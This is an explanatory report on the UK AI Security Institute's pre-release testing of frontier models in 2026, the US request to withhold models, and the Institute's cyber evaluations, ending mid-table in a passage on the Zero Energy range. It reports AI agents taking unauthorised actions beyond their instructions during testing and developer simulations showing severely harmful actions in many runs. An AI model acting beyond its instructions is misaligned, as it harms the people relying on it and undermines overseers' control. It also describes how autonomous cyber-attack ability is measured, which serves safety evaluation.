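# The UK AI Security Institute's testing of frontier models and the government's AI defence plans of October 2026

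## What the minister announced on 12 October 2026

The AI Security Institute is a research body inside the British government. Its scientists test the most capable AI models for dangerous abilities and weak protections, often before customers can use them. No law requires companies to submit their models for testing. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others give the Institute access under voluntary agreements, as the journalist Paul Sandle reported after interviewing the minister responsible. For some weeks in September 2026, it was unclear whether that access would continue.

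On 12 October 2026 the minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced in a speech at Imperial College London that the Institute was testing the latest generation of models, after talks with the developers and the US government. In a written statement to Parliament the same day, he named one of them, Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He also set out defence measures, most of which concern attacks that people carry out with AI, or AI systems that go beyond their instructions.

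A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so the models that count as frontier change with every major release. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line, with little human supervision. *Artificial intelligence update* (2026), Narayan's statement to Parliament on 7 September, explains that operators give the agent a task, usually with some facts about its surroundings or some rules, and leave it to run for hours or days without prescribing the steps in between. Over the summer, agents at OpenAI, Anthropic and the Institute took steps that their operators never intended, all during testing or development. Much of the October announcement responds to those cases.

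An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. Safeguards are the training, filters and monitoring a developer uses to try to stop a model from helping with harmful requests. Evaluators sometimes weaken the safeguards to find out what the model is capable of, and at other times leave them in place and try to get past them.

### The wording of the access claim

Narayan's written statement of 12 October, *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), gives the fullest account. He wrote that over the preceding weeks the government had worked with "the labs and the US government" to "retain access" for the Institute to the most powerful models before their release. He mentioned the King's gathering of leading AI developers at Dumfries House in Scotland and discussions at the UN General Assembly in New York. He also wrote that the Institute's scientists were "conducting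 rigorous evaluations of the latest generation of models, including Gemini 4 Argon", to find risks early and test safeguards.

The Cabinet Office's press release, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), contains nearly the same sentence. In it, the Cabinet Office describes the evaluations as "rigorous" and states that they cover "the latest generation of advanced AI models" and follow work with developers and the US government. The sentence does not name any model or mention access before release.

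According to Muncaster (2026), in *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*, Narayan revealed in the speech that the Institute had resumed testing frontier models, again with Gemini 4 Argon as the example. Muncaster added that the Trump administration had previously blocked all testing bodies outside the United States from accessing such models.

These accounts are not quite consistent, because "retain" implies that the institute never lost access, while "resumed" implies that its testing had stopped. "Resumed" is Muncaster's own word, not a quotation, so it cannot settle whether testing stopped. "Retain" is the minister's word, and a minister has an obvious interest in describing restored access as if it had never been interrupted.

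More importantly, the written statement leaves unclear whether the Institute had Gemini 4 Argon before Google's customers did. Narayan gave access before release as the purpose of the talks, and in the next sentence described testing of the model as under way. Together, the two sentences suggest that the Institute had it first. That may well be right, but he did not say so or give a date for the start of the tests. He also did not explain how many other models the word "including" covers, which companies built them, or what exactly the US government had agreed to.

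Still, it was unusual for him to name a model. In January 2026 a member of Parliament asked whether the Institute had received the newest models of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta before their release, as it had Google's Gemini 3. In his written answer, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Narayan replied that the government does not give "a running commentary on models being tested". Nine months later he named Gemini 4 Argon. That reference is the firmest part of the announcement, because Google could publicly contradict a false claim about its own model. The reference to the "latest generation" is much harder for an outsider to check.

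### Narayan and the Burnham government

Narayan was a venture capitalist before he went into politics, according to Sifted's *Kanishka Narayan named UK's first cabinet-level AI minister* (2026). He has been the MP for the Vale of Glamorgan, in Wales, since July 2024. In September 2025 he became a junior minister for AI and online safety in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, where his responsibilities already included the Institute.

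After becoming prime minister, Labour's Andy Burnham promoted Narayan to be the country's first Minister for Artificial Intelligence on 20 July 2026, with a joint post in the Cabinet Office and the new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (Sencicle, 2026, *Narayan appointed UK's first Minister for AI*). Narayan is a minister of state, the middle of three ministerial ranks, and he "attends" cabinet, meaning that he takes part in its meetings without the full membership that secretaries of state have. In the same reshuffle, Burnham dissolved the science department, which Rishi Sunak had created in 2023. Members of the House of Lords were soon pressing the government about what would happen to funding and strategy for AI and science (Saran, 2026, *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham's AI plans*).

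Two weeks before the Imperial speech, at the Labour Party's annual conference, Ahmed asked Narayan about a former Anthropic employee's warning that AI could cause human extinction (*U.K.'s AI lead calls for countries to 'harden and build defenses'*, Ahmed, 2026). Narayan replied that one has to take such warnings from inside the companies seriously, and that "testing is good but clearly insufficient". He was mostly focused on cyber attacks, but he was also concerned that AI tools would raise biological and chemical risks, and about models that go beyond what people have asked of them. He thought it took some severe "logical loops" to turn all this into a threat to human existence.

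In his 12 October speech, the minister spoke of crossing "the threshold into the age of super intelligence" (Narayan, 2026, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*). His language had become grander, but the measures still follow the September list fairly closely, dealing with cyber attacks and AI agents that overstep their limits. None of the measures in the written statement concerns biological or chemical weapons, although the September statement had included money for a biosecurity programme.

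### The Institute and its place in government

The Institute began in November 2023 and grew out of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The week before the summit, Sunak, then prime minister, argued in the *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023) that the world lacked "a shared understanding of the risks that we face". Making the case for a state testing body, he later told The Star in *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) that "companies can't be left to mark their own homework". Narayan told Parliament in *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that the Institute had tested more than 30 models by October 2025, some before release and some after.

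The Institute was called the AI *Safety* Institute until February 2025, when Peter Kyle, then science secretary, renamed it. Kyle (2025) told Parliament that the new name better reflected its remit, which was serious risks with security implications, namely the use of AI to develop chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyber attacks, or commit crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. Others in his department were responsible for bias and freedom of speech. Kyle said the Institute's work would not change, though he added a new criminal misuse team, which works with the Home Office.

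In October 2026 Narayan said the Institute had more than 100 technical specialists. Its directors are Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, who signed the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) at the end of November. According to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026), Jade Leung, who had helped set up the Institute, gave up her full-time posts as its chief technology officer and as the prime minister's AI adviser at the end of September for personal reasons, and became its vice-chair.

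When Burnham closed the science department, responsibility for the Institute passed to a new central body, the Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet. At the end of November, the Institute's website still listed it under the old department. The move puts the testers closer to the people who would have to act on a bad result and to those with the most to lose politically from one.

The same office houses the Prime Minister's AI Taskforce, which is easy to confuse with the Institute. Burnham launched the Taskforce in July 2026, modelled it on the Covid-19 Vaccines Taskforce, and appointed Lord Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser during the pandemic, as chair. Narayan leads it as minister. Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026) reported that Ollie Ilott, a senior civil servant, leads it from day to day. The Cabinet Office's *AI to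 power change at the heart of government* (2026) gave its original remit as economic growth, better public services and the spread of AI through the public sector. In the October statement, Narayan also gave it the lead on resilience to AI's risks. There is a practical case for having one unit both spread AI through the public sector and lead the work on its risks, since a department that adopts AI agents also has to secure them, but the two jobs will sometimes conflict.

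The Institute works on cyber security alongside the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's technical authority in that field. The NCSC advises organisations on protecting their systems and helps deal with serious attacks. According to the *Security Minister's speech to CYBERUK 2026*, it had handled over 200 nationally significant incidents in a year, more than double the previous year's number.

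### The other measures

Narayan called a major cyber attack on Britain, similar to a recent breach in Australia, "likely, if not inevitable", and presented the rest of the package as a response to that danger, according to *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* (Woollacott, 2026). He committed to some of the measures much more firmly than to others.

The minister's clearest decision was "an urgent extension" of a programme that uses frontier AI to find and repair vulnerabilities (flaws in software or its configuration that an attacker could use) in government systems. Two pilots had already dealt with more than a thousand vulnerabilities. The written statement contains no budget or timetable for the extension.

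The government's preparations for serious incidents with AI agents were still at the planning stage. Near the top of the written statement, Narayan promised to "establish a specialist capability" for such incidents, but further down he said only that the government was "developing our plans" for how it should respond, together with the NCSC, the Institute and the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport. He had already told Parliament on 7 September of £115 million for two programmes, one of which was to build this capability.

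The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was then before the House of Lords, would require operators of critical services such as health, energy and transport to identify and manage cyber threats. Narayan wrote that the government was "considering" how to strengthen the regime against AI-driven attacks and loss of control, in which an AI system acts outside human oversight and people cannot readily stop or correct it. One possibility was the reporting of near misses, events that could have caused serious harm but did not. Neither the written statement nor the press release, which uses the word "explore", commits the government to amending the bill, although Muncaster reported that there "will" be amendments.

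Narayan made a similar promise about AI verification, which covers methods for independently checking claims about how an AI system was built, tested or run. He promised to explore how British expertise in hardware could help, and the Cabinet Office deferred the details of any support to "the coming months".

Narayan also promised a National Cyber Action Plan "soon", but left the details to the security minister, Dan Jarvis, who was to set out the government's approach to cyber security and call on every business to do its share.

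Narayan wants the Institute to help shape common technical standards for AI in the G20 group of large economies, whose presidency Britain holds in 2027. The Institute fulfilled one of his smaller promises a few hours after the speech, when it published a first list of areas in which it wants to see progress. *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps* (Daws, 2026) describes the list as technical guidance on gaps in the training and evaluation of frontier models.

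In a request included in the Cabinet Office's press release, Narayan asked developers to take their own scientists' warnings seriously and to investigate anything a model does against their expectations. If they cannot adequately control the risks, he told them, "do not release the system". He announced no power to make them comply, but he promised to "legislate wherever necessary".

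## How the Institute gets models before release

Pre-release access means that a developer lets an outside body test a model before customers can use it. Developers give this access voluntarily, so they can release a model without giving the Institute access first, as Anthropic did at the start of September 2026. Later that month, Politico reported that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep new models from the Institute until the US government had tested them. By the time Narayan spoke at Imperial College on 12 October, the US government had reportedly changed its position.

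### What a developer hands over

The Institute can start work once a developer lets its researchers use an unreleased model. According to Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, Anthropic said in September 2025 that it had given government researchers access to its systems at several stages of development, in configurations the public never sees, along with internal security information. The researchers also worked with early safeguards and with data on Anthropic's classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous material, and looked for ways around these protections.

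What testers can learn depends on which version of a model they receive. In June 2026 Anthropic launched two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, that share one underlying system. Quartz (2026) explained that Fable 5 is for general use and has classifiers that block answers in risky fields such as cyber security, while Mythos 5 goes only to vetted organisations and runs with some of those blocks removed. Testers with only Fable 5 could find out how well the blocks hold, but would learn much less about what the system can do for someone who gets past them. The Institute would therefore learn less if it had to wait for launch day and use the public version.

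It is less clear how long the testers get. Anthropic said that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 went through thousands of hours of red-teaming (simulated attacks on a model's safeguards) before launch, and that nobody found a universal jailbreak (a single method that defeats the safeguards on nearly any request). But the US government, the Institute and outside organisations shared that work, so the total doesn't show how many days the Institute had.

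OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. The following week, a Cabinet Office spokesperson said that the Institute had tested the model "only last week", before the public release, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. If the spokesperson meant that literally, at least some of the testing took place in the last few days before launch, when OpenAI had little time to act on a bad result.

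The Institute gives its results to the developer, who can use them to fix the weaknesses the testers found. Ticong reports that Anthropic changed its defences in response to some of them. The Institute also informs policymakers in Britain and allied governments about new capabilities and risks, according to its own summary of its work. It makes some findings public, including an April 2026 evaluation of the cyber skills of Anthropic's first Mythos model, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

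The Institute has no legal power to obtain a model, to insist on a version with weaker safeguards, or to delay a launch because of what it finds. A company that refuses a request does not have to explain why.

Developers have reasons to cooperate, since they get skilled people attacking their safeguards before criminals do. On 3 August 2026 Narayan told Sandle that the Institute had early access to almost every frontier model from a Western company, and that the United States was the only other country with such access. He also said the government would look at regulation if the voluntary system stopped protecting the public. Within a month, Anthropic released a model that the Institute had not seen.

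### American limits on foreign users, June to August 2026

The US government had already shown in June that it could cut foreigners off from Anthropic's models. Days after the launch of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, it ordered the company to deny both models to foreign nationals in the United States and abroad, and Anthropic disabled the models. According to Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, the Department of Commerce was worried that users could get around the models' guardrails.

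Fiona Phillips, a lawyer at Marks & Clerk, explains in SC Media UK's *What US AI Restrictions Mean For UK Security Leaders* that export controls on goods such as semiconductors generally set out restrictions in advance so that companies can plan around them. She says this order was unusual because it came with little notice and applied by nationality rather than location. Legion, a legal AI start-up, went to court on 23 June because its developers in Canada had lost access.

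Later in June the White House asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to a small number of government-approved partners. On 1 July foreign users regained access to Fable 5, subject to nationality checks. Mythos 5 remained available only to approved organisations.

The Institute seems to have kept its access throughout. Ticong points out that after a government review, Mythos 5 was open only to selected organisations in the United States, but the Institute was still allowed to test it. Its researchers certainly had the model over the summer, because it was involved in most of the unauthorised actions by AI agents that they reported in August. The US government could therefore make an exception for an allied government's testers under rules that shut out foreign customers, so the June limits alone do not explain what happened to the next Mythos model.

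The US government was meanwhile building its own system for testing models before release. The Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cyber security, briefed leading AI companies on a planned executive order that would let intelligence and other agencies review advanced models before release, according to a report in the Information cited in Reuters' *White House briefs AI firms on plans for model review*. *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry ‘unpredictable’ governance* (Gioino, 2026) reported that by 4 August the administration had finished a voluntary framework for testing the cyber security risks of frontier models and was discussing it with the companies. From August, both the American and British governments were relying on companies, nearly all of them American, to volunteer the same models.

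### The exclusion from Claude Mythos 5.1

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on 1 September, together with Claude Fable 5.1 for general use. About a week later the Financial Times reported that the company had not given Mythos 5.1 to the Institute beforehand, although comparable organisations in the United States had received it.

According to The Next Web, this was the first time any company had kept a major model from the Institute before launch. Jones and ITPro say only that it was the first time Anthropic had done so. Their narrower claim is safer because the government does not normally say which models the Institute has received.

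The Financial Times based its report of the exclusion on people familiar with the matter, but the claim no longer depends on them. The Cabinet Office did not deny it when asked. Its spokesperson said that the Institute continued to work closely with companies, "including Anthropic", and pointed to the test of GPT-6 Astra. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) then reported that Henry de Zoete, who had just taken over as the Institute's director, had publicly acknowledged that it lacked access to Anthropic's model. *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (UKTN, 2026) had announced his appointment in August and noted that he played a key role in setting up the Institute. His acknowledgement is the best evidence for the exclusion, because he was in a position to know and had nothing to gain from admitting it.

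Anthropic gave no reason. The closest it came was in its launch announcement, where it wrote that Mythos 5.1 was "only available to a set of US organisations" and that it was working with the US government to extend access to more domestic and international partners as quickly as possible. This passage concerns who could use the finished model and does not mention the Institute or testing before release, but it shows that Anthropic was not deciding alone which foreigners would get the model. Customers were to get it through two schemes, one for defensive security professionals and one for life scientists. Anthropic said it had developed the second in partnership with the US government.

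British officials told the Financial Times they feared a wider protectionist shift among American AI companies, in line with the Trump administration. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) described a fear in Britain that only the US government would review frontier models.

The White House request that Politico reported two weeks later may explain why comparable American organisations got Mythos 5.1 and the Institute did not, although Politico did not establish when the request was made, and it may have come after 1 September. Another possible explanation is that Anthropic paused some external cyber evaluations while it tightened containment and monitoring, after the unauthorised actions in the Institute's tests that summer. The pause may have included the Institute's work on Mythos 5.1, but this explanation fits the facts less well because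 a general pause would have affected the American organisations too.

GPT-6 Astra complicates that explanation. OpenAI rated Astra's cyber security capability as "critical", so if Washington was keeping dangerous cyber models from foreign testers at the start of September, Astra should have been among the first it withheld. Yet the Institute tested Astra before release, in the same week that Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without the Institute testing it. American agencies may already have finished with Astra by then, or the request may have come later. Anthropic may also have been more cautious than OpenAI after having two models shut down in June.

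The Institute could still examine Fable 5.1, which runs on the same underlying model as Mythos 5.1, once it was on general release. But Fable 5.1 blocks some of the cyber and biological work that Mythos 5.1 will do, which is the work a security institute most wants to see. The Institute also could not check Anthropic's own findings on Mythos 5.1 before the launch. The company reported severely harmful actions in about 30% of simulated runs, down from roughly 80% for Mythos 5, and cautioned that the test does not predict real-world behaviour. An outside tester should try to reproduce this result, which is a large improvement if it holds up.

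The EU's cyber security agency, ENISA, did not have Mythos 5.1 either. It began testing Mythos 5 in September after months of talks.

Commentators disagreed about what the episode meant. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a London think tank, said it was "just the start of what is to come" and called any British AI strategy that relied on the Institute beyond the next two years "unserious". He argued that Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. On that view, a British-led network of institutes that depends on early access to American models can look like an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, was more worried about safety than about Britain's standing. He called the decision a "worrying precedent" and said the Institute has more capacity overall than CAISI, its American counterpart. If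 he is right about capacity, the United States also loses when the Institute cannot test a model, because weaknesses that British testers might have found stay in a product Americans use.

### The White House request

On 24 September Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the Institute until the US government had tested them. Politico cited a person familiar with the matter and a senior administration official, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). Politico added that Anthropic appeared to have complied so far.

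The next day a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg. Stan's account of the confirmation does not name the official, so the evidence for the request comes from unnamed people in the US and Britain. This is still much stronger evidence than a single leak, because the two governments had different interests in the story and agreed that it was true. Anthropic would not comment to Politico, and OpenAI would not comment to Bloomberg. The White House did not answer either outlet.

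The senior American official said the White House wanted to make sure that American systems were secure before partners received the models. The official told Politico that the developers were American companies and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model". The reasoning is presumably that a model good enough to find unknown vulnerabilities will find them in American networks too, so American defenders should have the first chance to fix them.

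Every extra group with early access does add another place from which a model or its findings could leak. But the Institute was hardly the weakest point. Geoffrey Irving, its former chief scientist, told the Guardian in October that the AI companies' own security would not stop a hostile country from stealing their models. Keeping a model from an allied government's testers for a few weeks does not improve the companies' security.

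On its face, the policy only sets the order of testing, with the United States first and its partners afterwards. It could explain how the Institute came to test Astra. But the order may also determine whether the Institute gets a model before release, because developers rarely want to delay a launch. The request, as Politico described it, set no deadline for the American review, and if that review runs until launch day, the Institute gets the model when everyone else does.

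It is also unclear which models the request covered. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, linked it to three launched on 22 September, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and counted this as Anthropic's second refusal in a month. Reuters and Stan, working from the same Politico report, referred only to new models. Politico published two days after the launch. If Kelly is right, the White House must have either made its request before the launch or been trying to withhold something customers do not get, such as versions without the usual safeguards.

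Later accounts made the request sound firmer than the original report did. Politico used the word "asked" to describe what the White House had done. By 11 October, *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) said the White House had "ordered" American companies to stop sharing their latest models with British officials, and that this had led Anthropic to restrict Mythos 5.1. Muncaster, writing after Narayan's speech, said the administration had blocked every testing body outside the United States. Nothing in the September reports supports a legal order or a ban that wide. The difference may not have mattered much to Anthropic, which had received an actual order from the same government in June.

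### Dumfries House, New York and the reversal

In his statement of 12 October, Narayan said that two sets of talks, in Scotland and New York, had helped the Institute keep its access. The Scottish meeting was on 17 September, a week before Politico's report, at Dumfries House in Ayrshire, the headquarters of the King's charity. King Charles had invited senior people from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the chipmaker Nvidia. OpenAI sent its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, and Narayan represented the government.

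The meeting's public purpose was much broader than access to models. Chan (2026), in *The king and AI*, reported that the participants would discuss how AI could benefit society, and that the palace hoped to "advance thinking" on principles that companies and the wider public could support. *King Charles meets artificial intelligence leaders as safety concerns swirl* (Associated Press, 2026) reported that the King urged the executives to make sure that AI remains under control. Chan does not mention talks about the Institute or name any American official among the guests. Narayan could plausibly have raised the matter privately with the companies that day, a week after the news about Mythos 5.1. If he did, the executives could have told him what Washington had asked of them, but they could not have withdrawn the request.

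Burnham met President Trump at the UN headquarters in New York on 22 September, during the General Assembly. Narayan referred only to "discussions" there and did not say who took part or whether the two leaders talked about the Institute. Politico's report came out on 24 September and a British official confirmed it the next day, so the matter was apparently still unresolved after the leaders met.

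The Telegraph reported on 11 October, the evening before Narayan's speech, that the US administration had withdrawn its request and that American developers could now give the Institute early access without getting into trouble with the White House. Representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond when Reuters asked them about it, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Butcher, citing the Telegraph, adds that Narayan had lobbied privately and that the decision restored the Institute's access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

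Google DeepMind's place on that list is odd, because the September reports mentioned a request only to OpenAI and Anthropic. Either the request had been wider than Politico knew, or the Telegraph was listing the three leading developers without meaning that each had stopped sharing. The one model Narayan named in his announcement was Google's. If Google had never stopped giving its models to the Institute, the test of Gemini 4 Argon is little evidence that Washington had changed course on the other two companies.

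Narayan's statement the next day supports the Telegraph's account but does not quite confirm it. He said the government had worked with the US government as well as the companies to keep early access, which would hardly have been necessary if Washington had no say. He did not mention the request or its withdrawal, and none of these reports names an American official who confirms either.

The Institute's restored access is fragile because Washington reportedly made and withdrew its request in private, and could make another without announcing it. The Telegraph's report is also consistent with American agencies still testing each model first, as the official had described in September, and the Institute testing it afterwards but before launch. McBride's prediction of a steady loss of access looks weaker after the reversal, but his point about dependence looks stronger. A cabinet-level minister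 needed weeks of diplomacy to recover access that the government had described in early August as a settled British advantage.

### Which models the Institute had

The table shows what is known about the Institute's access to the main models of 2026 up to Narayan's speech, and who said so.

| Model | Launch | The Institute's access | Who said so |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Claude Mythos model (Anthropic) | April | Received it in April | Press reports; the Institute published its results |
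| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | June | Tested both before launch | Anthropic |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 (Anthropic) | 1 September | None before launch | Unnamed sources, then the Institute's director |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 3 September | Tested it before launch | A Cabinet Office spokesperson |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic), GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna (OpenAI) | 22 September | Reportedly withheld at Washington's request | Press reports based on unnamed sources |
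| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | Autumn | Testing it on 12 October, possibly before launch | The minister |

By 12 October, people speaking on the record had confirmed that the Institute had tested recent models from all three leading developers. Google's was the only one that Narayan named as part of the latest generation. The most recent confirmed test of an OpenAI model was of Astra, almost six weeks earlier. For Anthropic, it was of models launched in June, which the company had since replaced. Narayan's wording could cover Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5, and the Telegraph's report makes it plausible that the Institute had one or both by then, but neither is confirmation.

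The reversal removed an American objection but did not oblige anyone to hand over later models. OpenAI and Anthropic were again free to decide for each release, as they had been before September. Outsiders usually learn of these decisions only when a company describes its testing at a launch or a government spokesperson mentions a model by name. In September The Next Web suggested judging whether Mythos 5.1 had been an exception by seeing whether Anthropic's next frontier model reached the Institute before release. Opus 5.5 came out less than two weeks later and, if Kelly's reading is right, the Institute did not receive it beforehand.

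## How the Institute measures dangerous capabilities

The Institute's scientists use capability evaluations to estimate how much harm a person could do with a model, and how much the model could do with little direction. They give the model difficult tasks and count how many it completes. They cannot tell from the results whether an ordinary user could get the same help, because the developer's safeguards are off in some of these tests.

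The Institute is most concerned about AI models' skill at cyber attacks, their knowledge of chemistry and biology that could help someone make a weapon, and their autonomy, meaning how much an AI agent can do without human help.

### One evaluation from start to finish

The AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the first of Anthropic's Mythos models in April 2026 and described the tests in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The most demanding test concerned an intruder who has already got into a company's network and uses an AI agent to take over the rest of it.

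To measure this, the Institute used a cyber range, a simulated computer network on which it can test attack skills without touching real systems. The range, called "The Last Ones", imitates a corporate network of about 20 machines in four sections. An attack on it has 32 steps, from surveying the network to controlling all of it. In the February 2025 talk *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, Ghanem (2025) explained that the Institute first adapted public hacking challenges, then began building its own ranges so that they would match its models of how AI could cause harm.

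The agent consists of a model and a scaffold, the software that lets the model use tools and break a task into parts. The testers give the agent a goal, such as finding a protected piece of data, and it works by itself over many steps. The AI Security Institute explained this process in its account of a later exercise, which tested seven models in 122 runs on two ranges. The agent's budget is counted in tokens, the words and fragments of words that a model reads and writes. For The Last Ones, the limit was 100 million tokens per run.

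A model can succeed at a task once and fail at it the next time, so the Institute repeats each test. Mythos Preview attempted The Last Ones ten times and completed all 32 steps in three attempts, becoming the first model to finish the range. The Institute also averages the number of steps completed across all runs, which was 22 for Mythos Preview.

Most of Mythos Preview's lead came from the three runs in which it completed all 32 steps. Its ten runs averaged 22 steps, or 220 in total, and the three complete runs account for 96 of those. The other seven runs therefore covered about 124 steps, or roughly 18 each, which is only slightly more than the average of 16 for the older Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model.

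Ten runs is a small sample, so a model that finishes three times could plausibly have a true success rate anywhere from about 10% to 60%. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 later finished the same range in two of ten attempts, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. A difference of one run is too small to rank GPT-5.5 below Mythos Preview.

The Institute estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete The Last Ones. This figure is a judgement, so it is much less precise than the count of steps.

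In the last stage, the Institute reports what the scores imply about a model's abilities outside the test. In April, it concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own once someone had given it network access. The range had no active defenders or defensive software, and it did not penalise the agent for actions that would have set off an alarm in a real company. The Institute therefore could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended target.

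These scores depend heavily on the computing budget. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, a paper from the Institute, compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on a 32-step corporate range and a seven-step industrial one. Performance rose with the logarithm of the computing budget, so each doubling of the budget added about the same amount of progress. The researchers found no point at which this stopped. Mythos Preview was also still improving when it reached its limit of 100 million tokens. Every range score therefore reflects the budget used in the test, and an attacker who spends more than the testers did should expect to get further.

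### Single-skill tasks

Cyber ranges are slow to build, and when a model gets stuck on one, it can be hard to tell which skill it lacks. The Institute also has a large set of shorter tests, which it calls narrow cyber tasks. Many are capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model must find a weakness in a system and use it to retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag. A computer can check the flag, so scoring needs no human judgement.

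The full set has 96 tasks. The Institute uses 70 of them for comparisons with older models, sorted by the experience a person would need. Eighteen are for people with a technical background but little knowledge of security, 25 are for apprentices with one to three years' experience, 19 are for practitioners with three to ten years, and eight are for experts with more than ten. The tasks cover skills such as finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, working out what a program does from its compiled code, attacking websites, and cryptography.

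Models have moved up these levels quickly. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, they completed apprentice tasks just over 10% of the time in early 2024 and about 50% of the time by October 2025, the end of the period it covers. No model could complete an expert task before April 2025. A year later, Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of its attempts at expert tasks.

In the later comparison Digital Watch reported, GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% on expert tasks, Mythos Preview 68.6%, GPT-5.4 52.4% and Claude Opus 4.7 48.6%. Mythos Preview's scores in the two reports differ by more than the 2.8 points between it and GPT-5.5. The tasks or the runs presumably changed between reports, so comparing models within one report is safer than comparing them across both. A few tasks can also change the average a lot at the expert level.

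A model that succeeds on these tasks may still be unable to carry out a whole attack, because real attacks join dozens of steps across many machines and an early mistake can ruin every later step. Ghanem listed the weaknesses of capture-the-flag tests as a lack of realism, limited complexity and poor representation of defenders' monitoring. The ranges were meant to fix all three, but they have addressed realism and complexity much better than monitoring.

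### Time horizons

The results of the short tasks can also give a single measure of progress over time, called the time horizon. This is the length of task that a model completes at a set success rate, measured by how long the task would take a skilled human. A model with a 50% time horizon of one hour succeeds about half the time on tasks that would take an expert an hour.

The Institute takes its method from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Experts first estimate how long each task would take a person. The model attempts all the tasks, and analysts fit a curve to its successes and failures. METR's curve gives the probability of success on a task of length *t* as 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b log t)), where *a* reflects the model's general ability and *b* reflects how steeply its success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve gives a 50% chance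 of success. The 80% horizon is always shorter, because a model is more reliable on shorter tasks.

On this measure, models' horizon rose from under ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour by mid-2025. In November 2025 the Institute estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, counting from late 2024, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* The new rate multiplies the horizon by almost six in a year, compared with about 2.8 at the earlier rate.

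Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above both trends. AISI said it was unclear whether they marked the start of a new, faster trend. That caution was reasonable given only two models.

In a separate study with ten security professionals, the AI safety firm Lyptus Research found a similar rate, a doubling every 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. The firm estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex could do tasks of roughly three hours with 50% success. The agreement makes it less likely that the Institute's result is specific to its own tasks, but both studies follow METR's method and would share its faults.

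One of these faults is that the human times in the Institute's set are estimates. Another is the low token limit. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* notes that the 4.7-month figure is for an 80% success rate with a limit of 2.5 million tokens. That is a fortieth of what an agent could use on The Last Ones. The method also needs tasks that the best models fail. The comparison set has only eight expert tasks, so the Institute has little material for measuring a model that completes most of them.

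### Zero Energy

After April the Institute built a series of harder ranges in consultation with the NCSC. On 1 December 2026 it published results from the hardest, Zero Energy, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* and an accompanying technical report.

Zero Energy simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The designers deliberately left a weak route in the earlier ranges for the model to find, but they left none in Zero Energy, so an agent had to find a way through that they had not planned. The range also had stronger security controls. It took five months to design, build and secure, and the Institute expected it to remain difficult for some time.

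Experts searched the range's design for weaknesses before any model attempted it. The Institute built the range with the security firm SpecterOps, and the NCSC reviewed the design, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). The work included threat modelling, in which designers consider how an attacker might get in and what they would target. Such reviews make obvious mistakes less likely, but they cannot prove that a network has no way through it, and this network had one.

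The Institute tested three OpenAI models with their cyber safeguards disabled. The table gives the results.

| Model | Runs solved | Median time to solve | Median cost to solve |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
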